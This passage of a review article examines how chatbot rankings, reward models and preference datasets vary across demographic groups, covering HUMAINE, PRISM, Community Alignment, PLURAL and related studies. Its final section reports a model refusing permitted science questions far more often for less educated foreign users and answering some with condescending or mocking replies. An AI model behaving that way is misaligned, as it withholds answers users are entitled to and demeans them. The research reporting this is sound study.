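Ties made up 10% of the overall verdicts but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. People have little chance to judge a model's ethics in a chat about recipes or football. The trust question also measures how reliable a model seems rather than how accurate it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that won overall, ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of standardised tests.

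### A shared skill with adjustments for each group

Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each stratum would leave little data per chatbot. Each of the 28 chatbots would have an average of 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum, so a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

Petrova and colleagues instead fitted one hierarchical model to all the votes. It gives each chatbot a skill that applies to everyone, plus a positive or negative adjustment for each group. For a given person, chatbot X's advantage over chatbot Y is

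(X's skill − Y's skill) + (X's adjustment − Y's adjustment) / √3,

where a chatbot's adjustment is the sum of those for the person's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties, turns this advantage into probabilities. If a is the advantage, then

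P(X wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^−a + t)

P(tie) = t / (e^a + e^−a + t).

The constant t is larger for questions on which people often call a tie. With t at 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The hierarchical part decides how seriously to take a difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot seems to do 0.3 better among people aged 18 to 34 than on average, and this figure has a standard error s. If adjustments for age are typically of size τ, the model keeps roughly this fraction of the difference:

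τ² / (τ² + s²).

If s and τ are both 0.15, the 0.3 shrinks to 0.15. If τ is 0.05 instead, it shrinks to 0.03. The model estimates τ from the votes, separately for age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups differ consistently across many chatbots, τ is larger and the age adjustments shrink less. Otherwise they shrink towards zero, which keeps small samples from producing large differences between the groups' rankings.

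The researchers also started by assuming that τ is small, about 0.08 on average. An adjustment of that size would turn an even contest into a split of about 52 to 48 among people who pick a winner. Because this assumption favors small group differences, any large ones in the results had to come from the votes.

The last step is post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their shares in the census. Suppose X leads Y by 0.05 in shared skill. After the division by √3, age adjustments add 0.25 to that lead among the youngest group, change nothing in the middle group and subtract 0.25 among the oldest. With t at 0.22, the results would be:

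| Age | X's advantage | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.30 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| 35–54 | 0.05 | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| 55 or over | −0.20 | 36% | 10% | 54% |

In a sample with equal numbers from each age group, X gets 52% of the points, counting a tie as half. In a population where 20% of adults are in the youngest group, 30% in the middle one and 50% in the oldest, X gets 49% and Y is ahead. The ranking depends on the mix of groups, as it did in the example of two communities, but post-stratification weights the groups to match a named population.

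### How ranks moved between groups

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best liked of the 28 models, and DeepSeek-V3 ranked second. Below these two, the estimates for several models overlapped, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The clearest example is Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries.

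Older people also called more ties. The share of ties for overall winner rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, a difference too large to be chance. The share rose from 32% to 39% on task performance but stayed between 17% and 20% at every age on communication style. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger users have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should accomplish. Older users may also have asked questions that both models answered well.

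The paper concludes that a single leaderboard is insufficient. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced the first results for 27 models, more cautiously reported that differences between groups did not fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Both can be true because Gemini can lead in almost every group while the runner-up depends on who votes. The announcement also described more disagreement by ethnicity than by politics, while the paper found the opposite. Both found the most disagreement by age, so that result is better supported than the order of the other two traits.

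### Tastes, topics and near ties

Younger and older people may have preferred different models because they asked about different things, not because they like different kinds of answers. Participants chose their own topics, most often health (12.9% of conversations), sports, technology and cooking. Suppose Magistral wins 60% of its comparisons on hobbies and 40% on health, whatever the user's age. If 70% of younger people's questions are about hobbies and 30% about health, and older people's are the reverse, the difference in topics alone would give Magistral a win rate of 54% among younger people and 46% among older people.

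Whether topic explains the age effect may not matter to a company choosing a chatbot for older customers, because those customers will bring their own topics too, but it matters to a developer who wants to know what to change. GPT-4.1 has already sorted the conversations by topic, and the dataset is public, so one could add topic to the statistical model and see how much of the age effect remains.

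The model also treats the effects of age, ethnicity and politics as additive. If older Democrats loved a chatbot that older Republicans and younger Democrats disliked, the model would have no separate adjustment for older Democrats and would spread their enthusiasm over all older people and all Democrats. Post-stratification relies on the same assumption, since it weights each trait separately. It also can't correct for traits outside the model, such as education. Weighting by age doesn't correct for the fact that people over 55 who do paid studies online are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age.

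Ranks make small differences look larger. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth on the overall leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On Arena's scale, the seventh-place model would win 50.3% of its comparisons with the tenth-place model. An average shift of 2.8 places can therefore come partly from nearly equal models swapping positions.

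Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the age result, although the figure of 2.8 places overstates the effect. The strata for ethnicity and politics were about as large as those for age, so noise alone should have moved ranks by about as much for all three. This argument is not conclusive, because a larger τ for age retains more noise along with more of the real differences.

Prolific has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells access to the kind of participants that the paper recommends. All three authors work there, and Sinha (2025) says in a company update that its customers include frontier AI labs. An independent analysis would therefore be useful, and the public data make one possible. Prolific has also published results that make demographics look less important.

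### The leaderboard since the paper

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and votes up to June 2026. Its preference ranking has three newer Gemini models in the top three places, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fourth and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth. This ranking uses a subset of the votes and is not the official leaderboard. It also predates Gemini 4, whose versions held the top three places on Arena in November. Prolific's *Leaderboards* page still describes HUMAINE as a comparison of 27 models.

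After Gemini 3 Pro joined the leaderboard in late 2025, VentureBeat reported that its trust score was 69%, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is the probability that a model ranks first on trust across the demographic groups, not the share of users who trusted it. The 16% is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which at one point ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first on all five questions but elsewhere ranks DeepSeek-V3 first on communication style.

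The June report states that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Much of the evidence concerns judging style, such as whether a person's overall verdict matches their answers to the other four questions, and how much they wrote in their comments. Even if the 1% applied to the choice of model, there could still be large differences between groups. Suppose half the users are young and half old, and model X wins 55% of votes among the young and 45% among the old. Age then explains exactly 1% of the variance in individual votes, yet the two groups disagree about which model is better.

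DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific explains this gap with the same distinction, describing the first group of models as heavy on substance and the second as stronger on style.

Prolific found much larger differences between people with different judging styles. For instance, a model's share of wins could differ by 25 to 40 points between people who preferred one model on every quality and people who decided on only one or two. But Prolific worked out the styles from the votes, so it can't use them to predict how a new user will vote. The company is now giving participants psychological questionnaires to look for traits that can predict this.

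### PRISM and the choice of raters

Before HUMAINE, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also found that rankings depend on who votes. Its 1,500 participants, some of whom later returned for PRISM-X, came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. For each opening message, a participant saw answers from up to four models and rated them on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Two thirds of the conversations were meant to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject.

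Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those on freely chosen ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and such differences in subject could produce an age gap in HUMAINE. Some of these shifts are surely noise, because random samples of 100 people disagreed widely about which of the top ten models was best.

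The researchers then asked who benefits when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, chose the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how well other people liked it. When the group was all men, the rest of the population tended to like the chosen model less. When the group was all White, the average rating across the whole population was, if anything, higher than when a representative sample chose, but non-White participants were worse off.

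When the most popular model in the US sample was among the four on offer, participants rated it highest only 45% of the time. Its three rivals split the rest, so most people could still prefer it to each rival in a pairwise comparison. If the rivals were equally strong, the top model would be 2.45 times as strong as each under a Bradley-Terry model extended to four options, and would beat any one of them 71% of the time.

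### One ranking per person

Model rankings might differ even more between individuals than between groups. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then used rank correlation to measure how closely each one matched the global ranking.

Ranking the models by Bradley-Terry strength gave an average correlation of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ranking them by Elo rating gave 0.43. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at 1,000 points and adjusts the ratings after each vote, with larger changes for more surprising results.

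Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is actively misleading for most users. They suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths people's rankings towards the aggregate. But each person's Elo ratings were calculated from that person's votes alone, so they contained no information about other people's preferences. Elo does pull ratings towards the common starting point of 1,000, but this favours no particular order. The Elo correlation of 0.43 must therefore come from the users' own votes. The Bradley-Terry rankings used the same votes but lost nearly all of that agreement, so their correlation of 0.04 reflects the method more than people's tastes.

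Sparse data is the likely reason. The users asked an average of 59 questions each, and the dataset has 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of a typical user's comparisons, or two or three for a user with 25 votes. Ignoring ties, an average model with three comparisons wins or loses all of them a quarter of the time. If it wins them all, Bradley-Terry has no finite best estimate of its strength, because a higher strength always makes the observed wins more probable, so the model can top that person's ranking after three lucky votes. In Elo, by contrast, a first win over an equally rated opponent adds only 16 points.

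How much of the remaining gap, between 0.43 and 1, is taste? A rough calculation shows what to expect if everyone had the same preferences. Suppose the logarithms of the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about 120 points on Arena's scale. An estimate based on n comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n, so the expected correlation with the true values is

0.7 / √(0.7² + 4/n).

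This gives 0.65 for a user with 59 votes and 0.48 for one with 25. The observed 0.43 is somewhat lower, so differences in taste or topic may contribute, but sparse data alone could explain most of the gap between 0.43 and 1. The result depends on the assumed spread of strengths, so a simulation using the real global ranking would be better. Another good test would be to split each person's votes in half and check whether the halves agree with each other more than with another person's votes.

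Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that people's rankings really do differ. They trained a neural network to predict a person's ratings of the models from the topics and style of their questions. Its error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry ratings than if it had predicted the average for everyone. However, the test used only 18 people, and the researchers had chosen the network's design by its results on the same 18, so the true reductions are probably smaller. HUMAINE's approach of shrinking uncertain differences towards the average would suit this problem well, because a person's ranking would differ from the global one only as far as their votes justify.

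### Leaderboards that represent a minority

Ranking models separately for each group or individual produces many lists. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) look for a single ranking that works for people who disagree. They assume that a user will try the top few models and keep the best one, so the top of the list should include a good model for each large group.

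Their criterion, local stability, comes from the theory of electing committees. A list of the top k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is a third of users. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, its top two and so on are all locally stable.

The paper gives an example with six models and two kinds of users:

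| Share of users | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 40% | F, E, D, C, B, A |

In every pairing, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from A to F. The top three, A, B and C, are the models that 40% of users like least. Those users all prefer F to each of the top three, and 40% is more than a third, so the ranking is not locally stable.

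Collecting more votes of the same kind would not expose the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population of ten equal groups in which every pairing also splits 60 to 40 in the same direction, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C, and the same top three suits them all. The two populations differ in which votes come from the same people. Bradley-Terry uses only the results of the pairings, so it can't distinguish the populations.

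In the first population, moving F up to second place solves the problem, since every user then finds their favourite in the top two. Finding such a ranking is harder when nobody knows the groups in advance. The proposed algorithm fills the top k places in rounds:

1. It chooses models for about half the places so that they suit as many users as possible.
2. It sets aside the users who now have a model they like well enough.
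3. It chooses models for about half of the remaining places in the same way, looking only at the users who are left, and repeats this until the list is full.

The algorithm produces a complete ranking by making lists of one, two, four, eight models and so on, then joining them in that order and leaving out repeats. It doesn't require data on anyone's age or politics, so it can also represent groups that no survey has defined.

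The algorithm's main drawback is that it requires many comparisons from the same person, and the number grows roughly in proportion to k. It also has to choose each pair based on earlier answers, so it can't use votes that a site has already collected. Few people vote that often. Of the 13,383 users in the Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, fewer than 1% had voted 25 times, and HUMAINE's paper has only about one comparison per participant.

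The proven guarantee is also weak. For a single list, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 16 times the limit, and for a full ranking, about 64 times. On a board of 20 models, the full-ranking bound of 64/k is always more than 100%, so it rules out nothing. The practical case for the method therefore rests on simulations.

Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from Arena and created simulated users in 20 clusters, one for each common type of prompt. Each user's preferences were a scrambled version of the Bradley-Terry ranking for their cluster. When users within a cluster agreed closely, the top four and top five models in the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability. With moderate agreement, only the top five did, and with little agreement, neither did. The new method and a simpler version that adds one model at a time were stable in every case.

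The simulation shows that Bradley-Terry could fail on a realistic set of models, but it doesn't show that the method fails Arena's actual users. Real people ask more than one type of question and, as PRISM-X showed, are less consistent than the simulated users, who always gave the same verdict on the same two models.

Local stability also protects only fairly large groups. A top three can leave out 30% of users, and a top five can leave out 19%. Unlike the leaderboards readers are used to, a stable ranking doesn't necessarily put better models higher. In the example, 60% of users would find their least favourite model in second place, so a site using the method would have to present the list as a set of models to try. Reordering can't help people if none of the models gives the kind of answer they prefer.

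## Community Alignment and the sameness of candidate answers

Preference tuning, like a leaderboard, is limited because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Researchers at Meta built a dataset called Community Alignment, first released in July 2025, to address this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply about giving themselves time to heal.

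Suppose religious and non-religious raters compare two pairs of replies, with these invented results:

| Answer A | Answer B | Religious raters choosing A | Non-religious raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Healing takes time." | "Be patient with yourself." | 55% | 55% |
| "May your faith give you strength." | "Healing takes time." | 80% | 20% |

The two groups want very different things, but the first pair shows no difference between them. Recruiting another 10,000 raters would only make the 55% estimate more precise. A reward model trained on pairs like the first would learn which secular reply is better worded, but nothing about faith.

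### People's choices and 21 models' answers

To find out how alike models' answers are, Zhang and colleagues compared them with people's choices on two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy and tolerance).

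The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four answers. Three were hand-picked to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balance between them, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score was the average.

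The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. People's scores centred on the middle and spread in every direction. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models' answers match only 41% of people's preferences.

That comparison probably overstates how much people differ. The main analysis excludes every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on each would rest on about three choices. After three choices, someone choosing at random among the three hand-picked answers would score off-centre 74% of the time and appear to lean towards one set of values. The models'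 scores are averaged over all the prompts, so they have much less of this noise.

Americans picked the default answer more often than the other three combined, so it can't have suited them badly. They may have liked its writing more than its values, since Llama wrote it without instructions to take any particular perspective. Adding these excluded choices back moved people's scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

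The finding about the models is stronger, because random noise would not push nearly all of them in the same direction. In Hindi, however, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The survey also found little difference between countries on either dimension. The variation was among people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion.

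### Independent and negatively correlated samples

Preference datasets usually get their candidates by independent sampling, in which each answer is generated without regard to the others. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability q, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁴.

Across the 21 models, only 15% of these four-answer sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If all prompts were alike, the 15% would mean that each answer had about a 4% chance (q) of being traditional, and only about 8% of pairs would contain one traditional answer and one of another kind. Drawing the four answers from different models barely helps when q is low for all of them. Making the output more random did not reliably help either, because it varies the wording more than the values.

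Negatively correlated sampling makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang and colleagues did this with a short prompt that asks one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

Negatively correlated answers varied more than independent ones even in small talk. Four independent GPT-4o answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!", and most asked what was on the user's mind. Of four negatively correlated answers, one said that slowing down for a conversation has value in itself, one offered to talk through the task, and one suggested working on it for five minutes first.

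To measure the effect on learning, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o played a user who held a given value and chose the answer in each set that best expressed it. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original did. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

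| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

A win rate of 50% means training changed nothing. One model with negatively correlated answers did far better than 21 models with independent answers. This is probably because the label is arbitrary when all candidates express a value equally, so the model can't learn from it.

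Zhang and colleagues' claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from independent samples is too strong, since some of the win rates exceed 60%. Their claim that negatively correlated sampling improves results for every method and value also has an exception. When they gave Llama 8B ten examples in its prompt instead of training it, its win rate on survival values was 43% with negatively correlated answers and 49% with PRISM's original ones.

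A more important limit is that no real group supplied the preferences. GPT-4o provided both the labels and the evaluation, which is a fair way to compare three sets of answers but doesn't show that traditional users would like the resulting model. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions. Four answers that differ in values could all be equally long and polite, and the data then couldn't show that a group prefers blunt one-line replies, as some forums do.

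### Who chose the answers in Community Alignment

Community Alignment uses this sampling method with real people. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, who chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. On the first turn, three were negatively correlated and the fourth was Llama's default. On later turns, all four were negatively correlated.

| Country | Language | Annotators |
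|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi or English | 1,192 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 703 |
| United States | English | 672 |
| Italy | Italian | 531 |
| France | French | 505 |

About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

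The communities in Community Alignment are national populations, not online forums. Annotators from Brazil share a language, but not moderators or rules about what makes a good reply. The dataset can therefore show what subgroups prefer, but not whether an answer fits a community's norms. If everyday values vary mostly within countries, as the survey found, sorting annotators by country may hide most of their disagreement.

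The annotators aren't typical of their countries either. All of them had to know some English because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. Half of the French annotators had at least some graduate education.

The instructions for generating the shared prompts also excluded politics, health and human rights. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then different people judged different answers. The shared prompts, which are the part of the dataset best suited to comparing groups, therefore omit some of the subjects on which groups are most likely to disagree.

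### Reward models and nine attributes

A reward model turns many people's choices into a single score, so preferences those choices don't reflect can be missing from the score too. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters against the choices of PRISM's participants. For each group, they calculated how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the participant had rated higher in a pair. They then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

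| Attribute | Average gap across nine models, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

The largest gaps are the least certain. The gap between the highest and lowest group tends to grow with the number of groups and with the noise in the smallest ones. Religion has ten groups, including three Sikh, five Hindu and six folk-religion participants. The three Sikh participants contributed 52 exchanges. Even if each exchange counted as independent, their agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is as large as most of the religion gaps. Small groups don't fully explain the large gaps, because one education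 group also had only three people and the education gaps were moderate. The evidence on ethnicity and location is stronger, with statistically significant differences for all nine models on ethnicity and eight on location.

The audit may also have missed real differences because it used PRISM's answers, which Zhang and colleagues found too alike to teach models much about values. If two answers are both secular, for example, a reward model biased against religious answers can still match everyone's preferences equally well.

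Li and colleagues' other test avoids this problem by creating answers that should differ. They prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of a given group, in at most 50 words, and had a reward model score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, where a reward is the logarithm of an answer's strength, a typical non-religious answer would beat a typical Buddhist one 71% of the time. Answers written as a non-binary person scored about 0.5 lower than those written as a man or a woman.

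But a model, rather than Buddhists, wrote the Buddhist answers. It may have produced a stereotype, as LLM judges may when prompted to answer as a particular group, and the reward model may have scored the answers lower because of the stereotype or its awkward wording.

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by training reward models to give paired answers from different groups the same score. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the average agreement gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy also fell, from 91.6% to 81.8% on a standard test of chat answers and from 84.9% to 73.9% on harder ones. Taken too far, the method could produce a reward model that treats all groups equally but is useless because it gives every answer the same score.

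### Abstracts from eight disciplines

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) used text written by experts instead of simulated answers. They took 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight disciplines on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, and treated each discipline as an occupational group. Eight reward models scored each abstract as a response to a prompt that gave the paper's title and asked for an abstract. Song and colleagues assumed that the abstracts' average quality was the same across disciplines, so a fair reward model should give every discipline the same average score.

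For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines had significantly different averages. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even small differences are statistically significant. To compare the size of the differences, Song and colleagues divided each model's largest gap between disciplines by that model's average reward, which gave figures from 10% to 263%.

These percentages mean little, because a reward has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would not change which answers a model prefers, but it could turn a gap of 250% into one of 5%. A better measure is the share of the variation in scores that discipline explains. It follows from the published F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

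7F / (7F + 15,992).

The share ranges from 3% to 18%, so discipline matters for every model, but most of the variation is among abstracts from the same discipline. Song and colleagues report that the two best models on the RewardBench leaderboard were also the fairest, but this measure supports that only for second-ranked ArmoRM, which has the lowest share at 3%. Top-ranked Nemotron has the second highest, at 16%. Among the other seven models, the better-ranked ones generally had smaller differences.

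The main objection is that abstracts from different disciplines differ in more than who wrote them. A mathematics abstract may be two sentences full of notation, while an economics abstract may explain a policy question in plain language. Reward models often score longer answers higher, and some titles make it easier to guess what the abstract should contain. Any of these could produce different scores without bias against mathematicians. Comparing abstracts of similar length and style would help, but it would not separate the effect of subject from that of authorship.

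*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used another design, in which a reward model scored identical responses to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Differences in the response can't explain that result, but the test measures how the model reacts to a stated identity rather than how well it reflects a group's preferences.

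### PLURAL and national values

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset, released in July 2026, in which each pair of candidate answers differs by design. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which includes interviews from 92 countries, and used language models to turn their survey answers into about 500,000 examples. Each example has a question the respondent might ask a chatbot, an answer that fits the respondent's stated values and an answer that goes against them.

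Agarwal and colleagues compared this data with Community Alignment in India and Brazil, two of the countries that both datasets cover. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each country's data from each dataset and gave each copy 900 dilemmas, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion. An LLM judge scored the responses on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers measured how far these scores were from the country's scores in GLOBE, a survey of middle managers.

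PLURAL brought the model closer to the target in both countries, with a 27.7% smaller error in India. Community Alignment helped moderately in India but not in Brazil, although it supplied more training examples. It had about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil, while PLURAL had about 18,000 for each.

Human evaluators saw a smaller difference. Seventy-two people judged which of two responses was more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model over the Community Alignment model was 62% in India, 52% in Brazil and 57% overall, and only the Indian result was statistically significant. The test used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the difference on ordinary prompts is probably smaller.

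This comparison suits PLURAL better than Community Alignment. The automated score and the question to evaluators are both about what is typical of a country, while Community Alignment records which answers individuals like. A model trained on Community Alignment could please Indian users more and still seem less typically Indian. In Japan, where the researchers tested PLURAL only against the original Llama, one evaluator said Japanese society values harmony but personally cared more about individual expression.

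Even PLURAL's models captured little of the difference between countries. On the nine dimensions, the real profiles of the five countries tested differed by an average of 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. The models trained for those countries differed by only 0.09, or 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised this to 30%, so the training method accounts for part of the shortfall.

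After training, the Indian model was still 0.94 points from India's profile, about twice the average distance between two countries. Some of its improvement may therefore come from a general shift toward several countries' profiles. Scoring the Indian model against Brazil's profile, and the Brazilian model against India's, would show how much of the improvement is specific to each country.

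## Answers that change with who the user seems to be

People can reasonably want different advice about competing with a colleague, but a factual question usually has the same correct answer for everyone. If a model answers correctly for a user who seems well educated and incorrectly for one who doesn't, the second user is worse off, regardless of their preferences.

Researchers look for such gaps with a counterfactual design. Unlike HUMAINE, where people chose their own topics, these studies keep the question fixed, change only the signs of who is asking, and compare the answers. The signs can be a description of the user, the user's own wording or a first name. The results depend heavily on which sign is used, and range from a gap of 26 percentage points to no detectable difference.

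### A biography before each question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short first-person biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered every question with a biography and, as a control, without one. The MIT researchers first released the work in 2024, and all three models are now several generations old.

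The researchers generated many of the biographies by asking GPT-4 to describe someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", adding "and speaks poor English" for some. To compare countries, they adapted real biographies of PhD students by changing the names and places, and used GPT-4 to help write less educated versions. The table shows SciQ accuracy in the country comparison, averaged over a male and a female version of each biography.

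| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| Highly educated, US | 95.9% | 95.1% | 89.7% |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.3% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| Highly educated, China | 96.0% | 95.5% | 90.6% |
| Less educated, US | 93.9% | 92.0% | 75.4% |
| Less educated, Iran | 93.4% | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| Less educated, China | 94.0% | 83.8% | 73.9% |

Being Iranian and being less educated lowered Claude's score more together than separately. Compared with its score for a highly educated American, Claude scored 3 points lower for a highly educated Iranian, 3 points lower for a less educated American, and 15 points lower for a less educated Iranian. In a second experiment, which used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, Claude scored 94.8% for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one. The latter was 26 points below its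 score without a biography.

Non-native English had a similar effect. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers than when the prompt included no user biography, and accuracy fell most for non-native speakers who were also less educated. The effects of country and language are hard to separate, though, because the researchers asked GPT-4 to word the foreign users' biographies as those users would say them in English.

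GPT-4's losses were small. Its SciQ score fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users in the country comparison, and the paired biographies made no significant difference. *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, is too broad in reporting significant drops for less educated and non-native users "across all three models and both datasets".

Llama's results depended heavily on the text of the biography. On SciQ, it scored about 90% with the PhD biographies of Americans. In the paired experiment, it scored 67% with the educated American's biography and 74% with the less educated American's. The gap between the two descriptions of a highly educated American was therefore larger than the gap between education levels. On TruthfulQA, several biographies raised Llama's score. Testing many biographies for each group would show how much of a gap comes from the trait and how much from incidental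 details.

### Refusals and broken English

Claude declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused about 2% of the time with or without these biographies. Refusals count against accuracy, so much of Claude's drop in accuracy with these users probably came from withheld answers rather than wrong ones. In one refusal quoted in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found many cases in which Claude refused a less educated user but answered the same question correctly for others.

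Claude declined to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia when they asked about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, weapons, drugs, Judaism or the 9/11 attacks.

The researchers also read Claude's refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One refusal included the stage direction "*speaks in simple, broken English*", which suggests another explanation, that Claude was playing the person in the biography instead of talking to them. The prompt placed a first-person biography directly before the question and did not specify who should answer. If Claude sometimes took the biography as a role, some of its wrong answers may be guesses about what the character would say. A real user would find such a reply insulting whatever the cause, but a clearer prompt might prevent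 it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference tuning contributes to the gaps. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their beliefs, and training may also teach a model to withhold an answer that could mislead someone. They tested only finished models, so they could not check this.

### How realistic a stated biography is

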